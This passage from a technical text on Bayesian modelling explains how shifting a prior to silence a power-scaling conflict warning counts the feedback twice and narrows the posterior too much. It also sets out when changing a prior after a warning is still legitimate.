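Tuning the prior to remove a warning can count the feedback twice. Suppose the prior on a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the feedback implies a weight of 3, also with standard deviation 1. Power-scaling indicates a possible conflict. The designer could remove the warning by moving the prior's mean to 3. The posterior would then have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and neither sensitivity would reach the threshold. But the new prior copies the likelihood, so the designer has counted the feedback twice, as if α were 2. The feedback alone supports a standard deviation of 1, so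 the posterior is too narrow.

Replacing the normal prior with a uniform one between −1 and 1 would also stop the check from giving a warning, even though the uniform prior would influence the inferred value more than the normal one did.

Changing a prior after a warning can still be legitimate. In the body-fat model, the researchers justified the change by the scale of the measurements, which would have been just as good a reason if the check had reported nothing. A designer can make it easier to judge whether a change is legitimate by writing down, before any feedback arrives, which priors are deliberate and which are only defaults. A warning about a default is then a reason to reconsider it. If the warning concerns a deliberate prior, the designer should first look at the answers and the model of the person who gave them.
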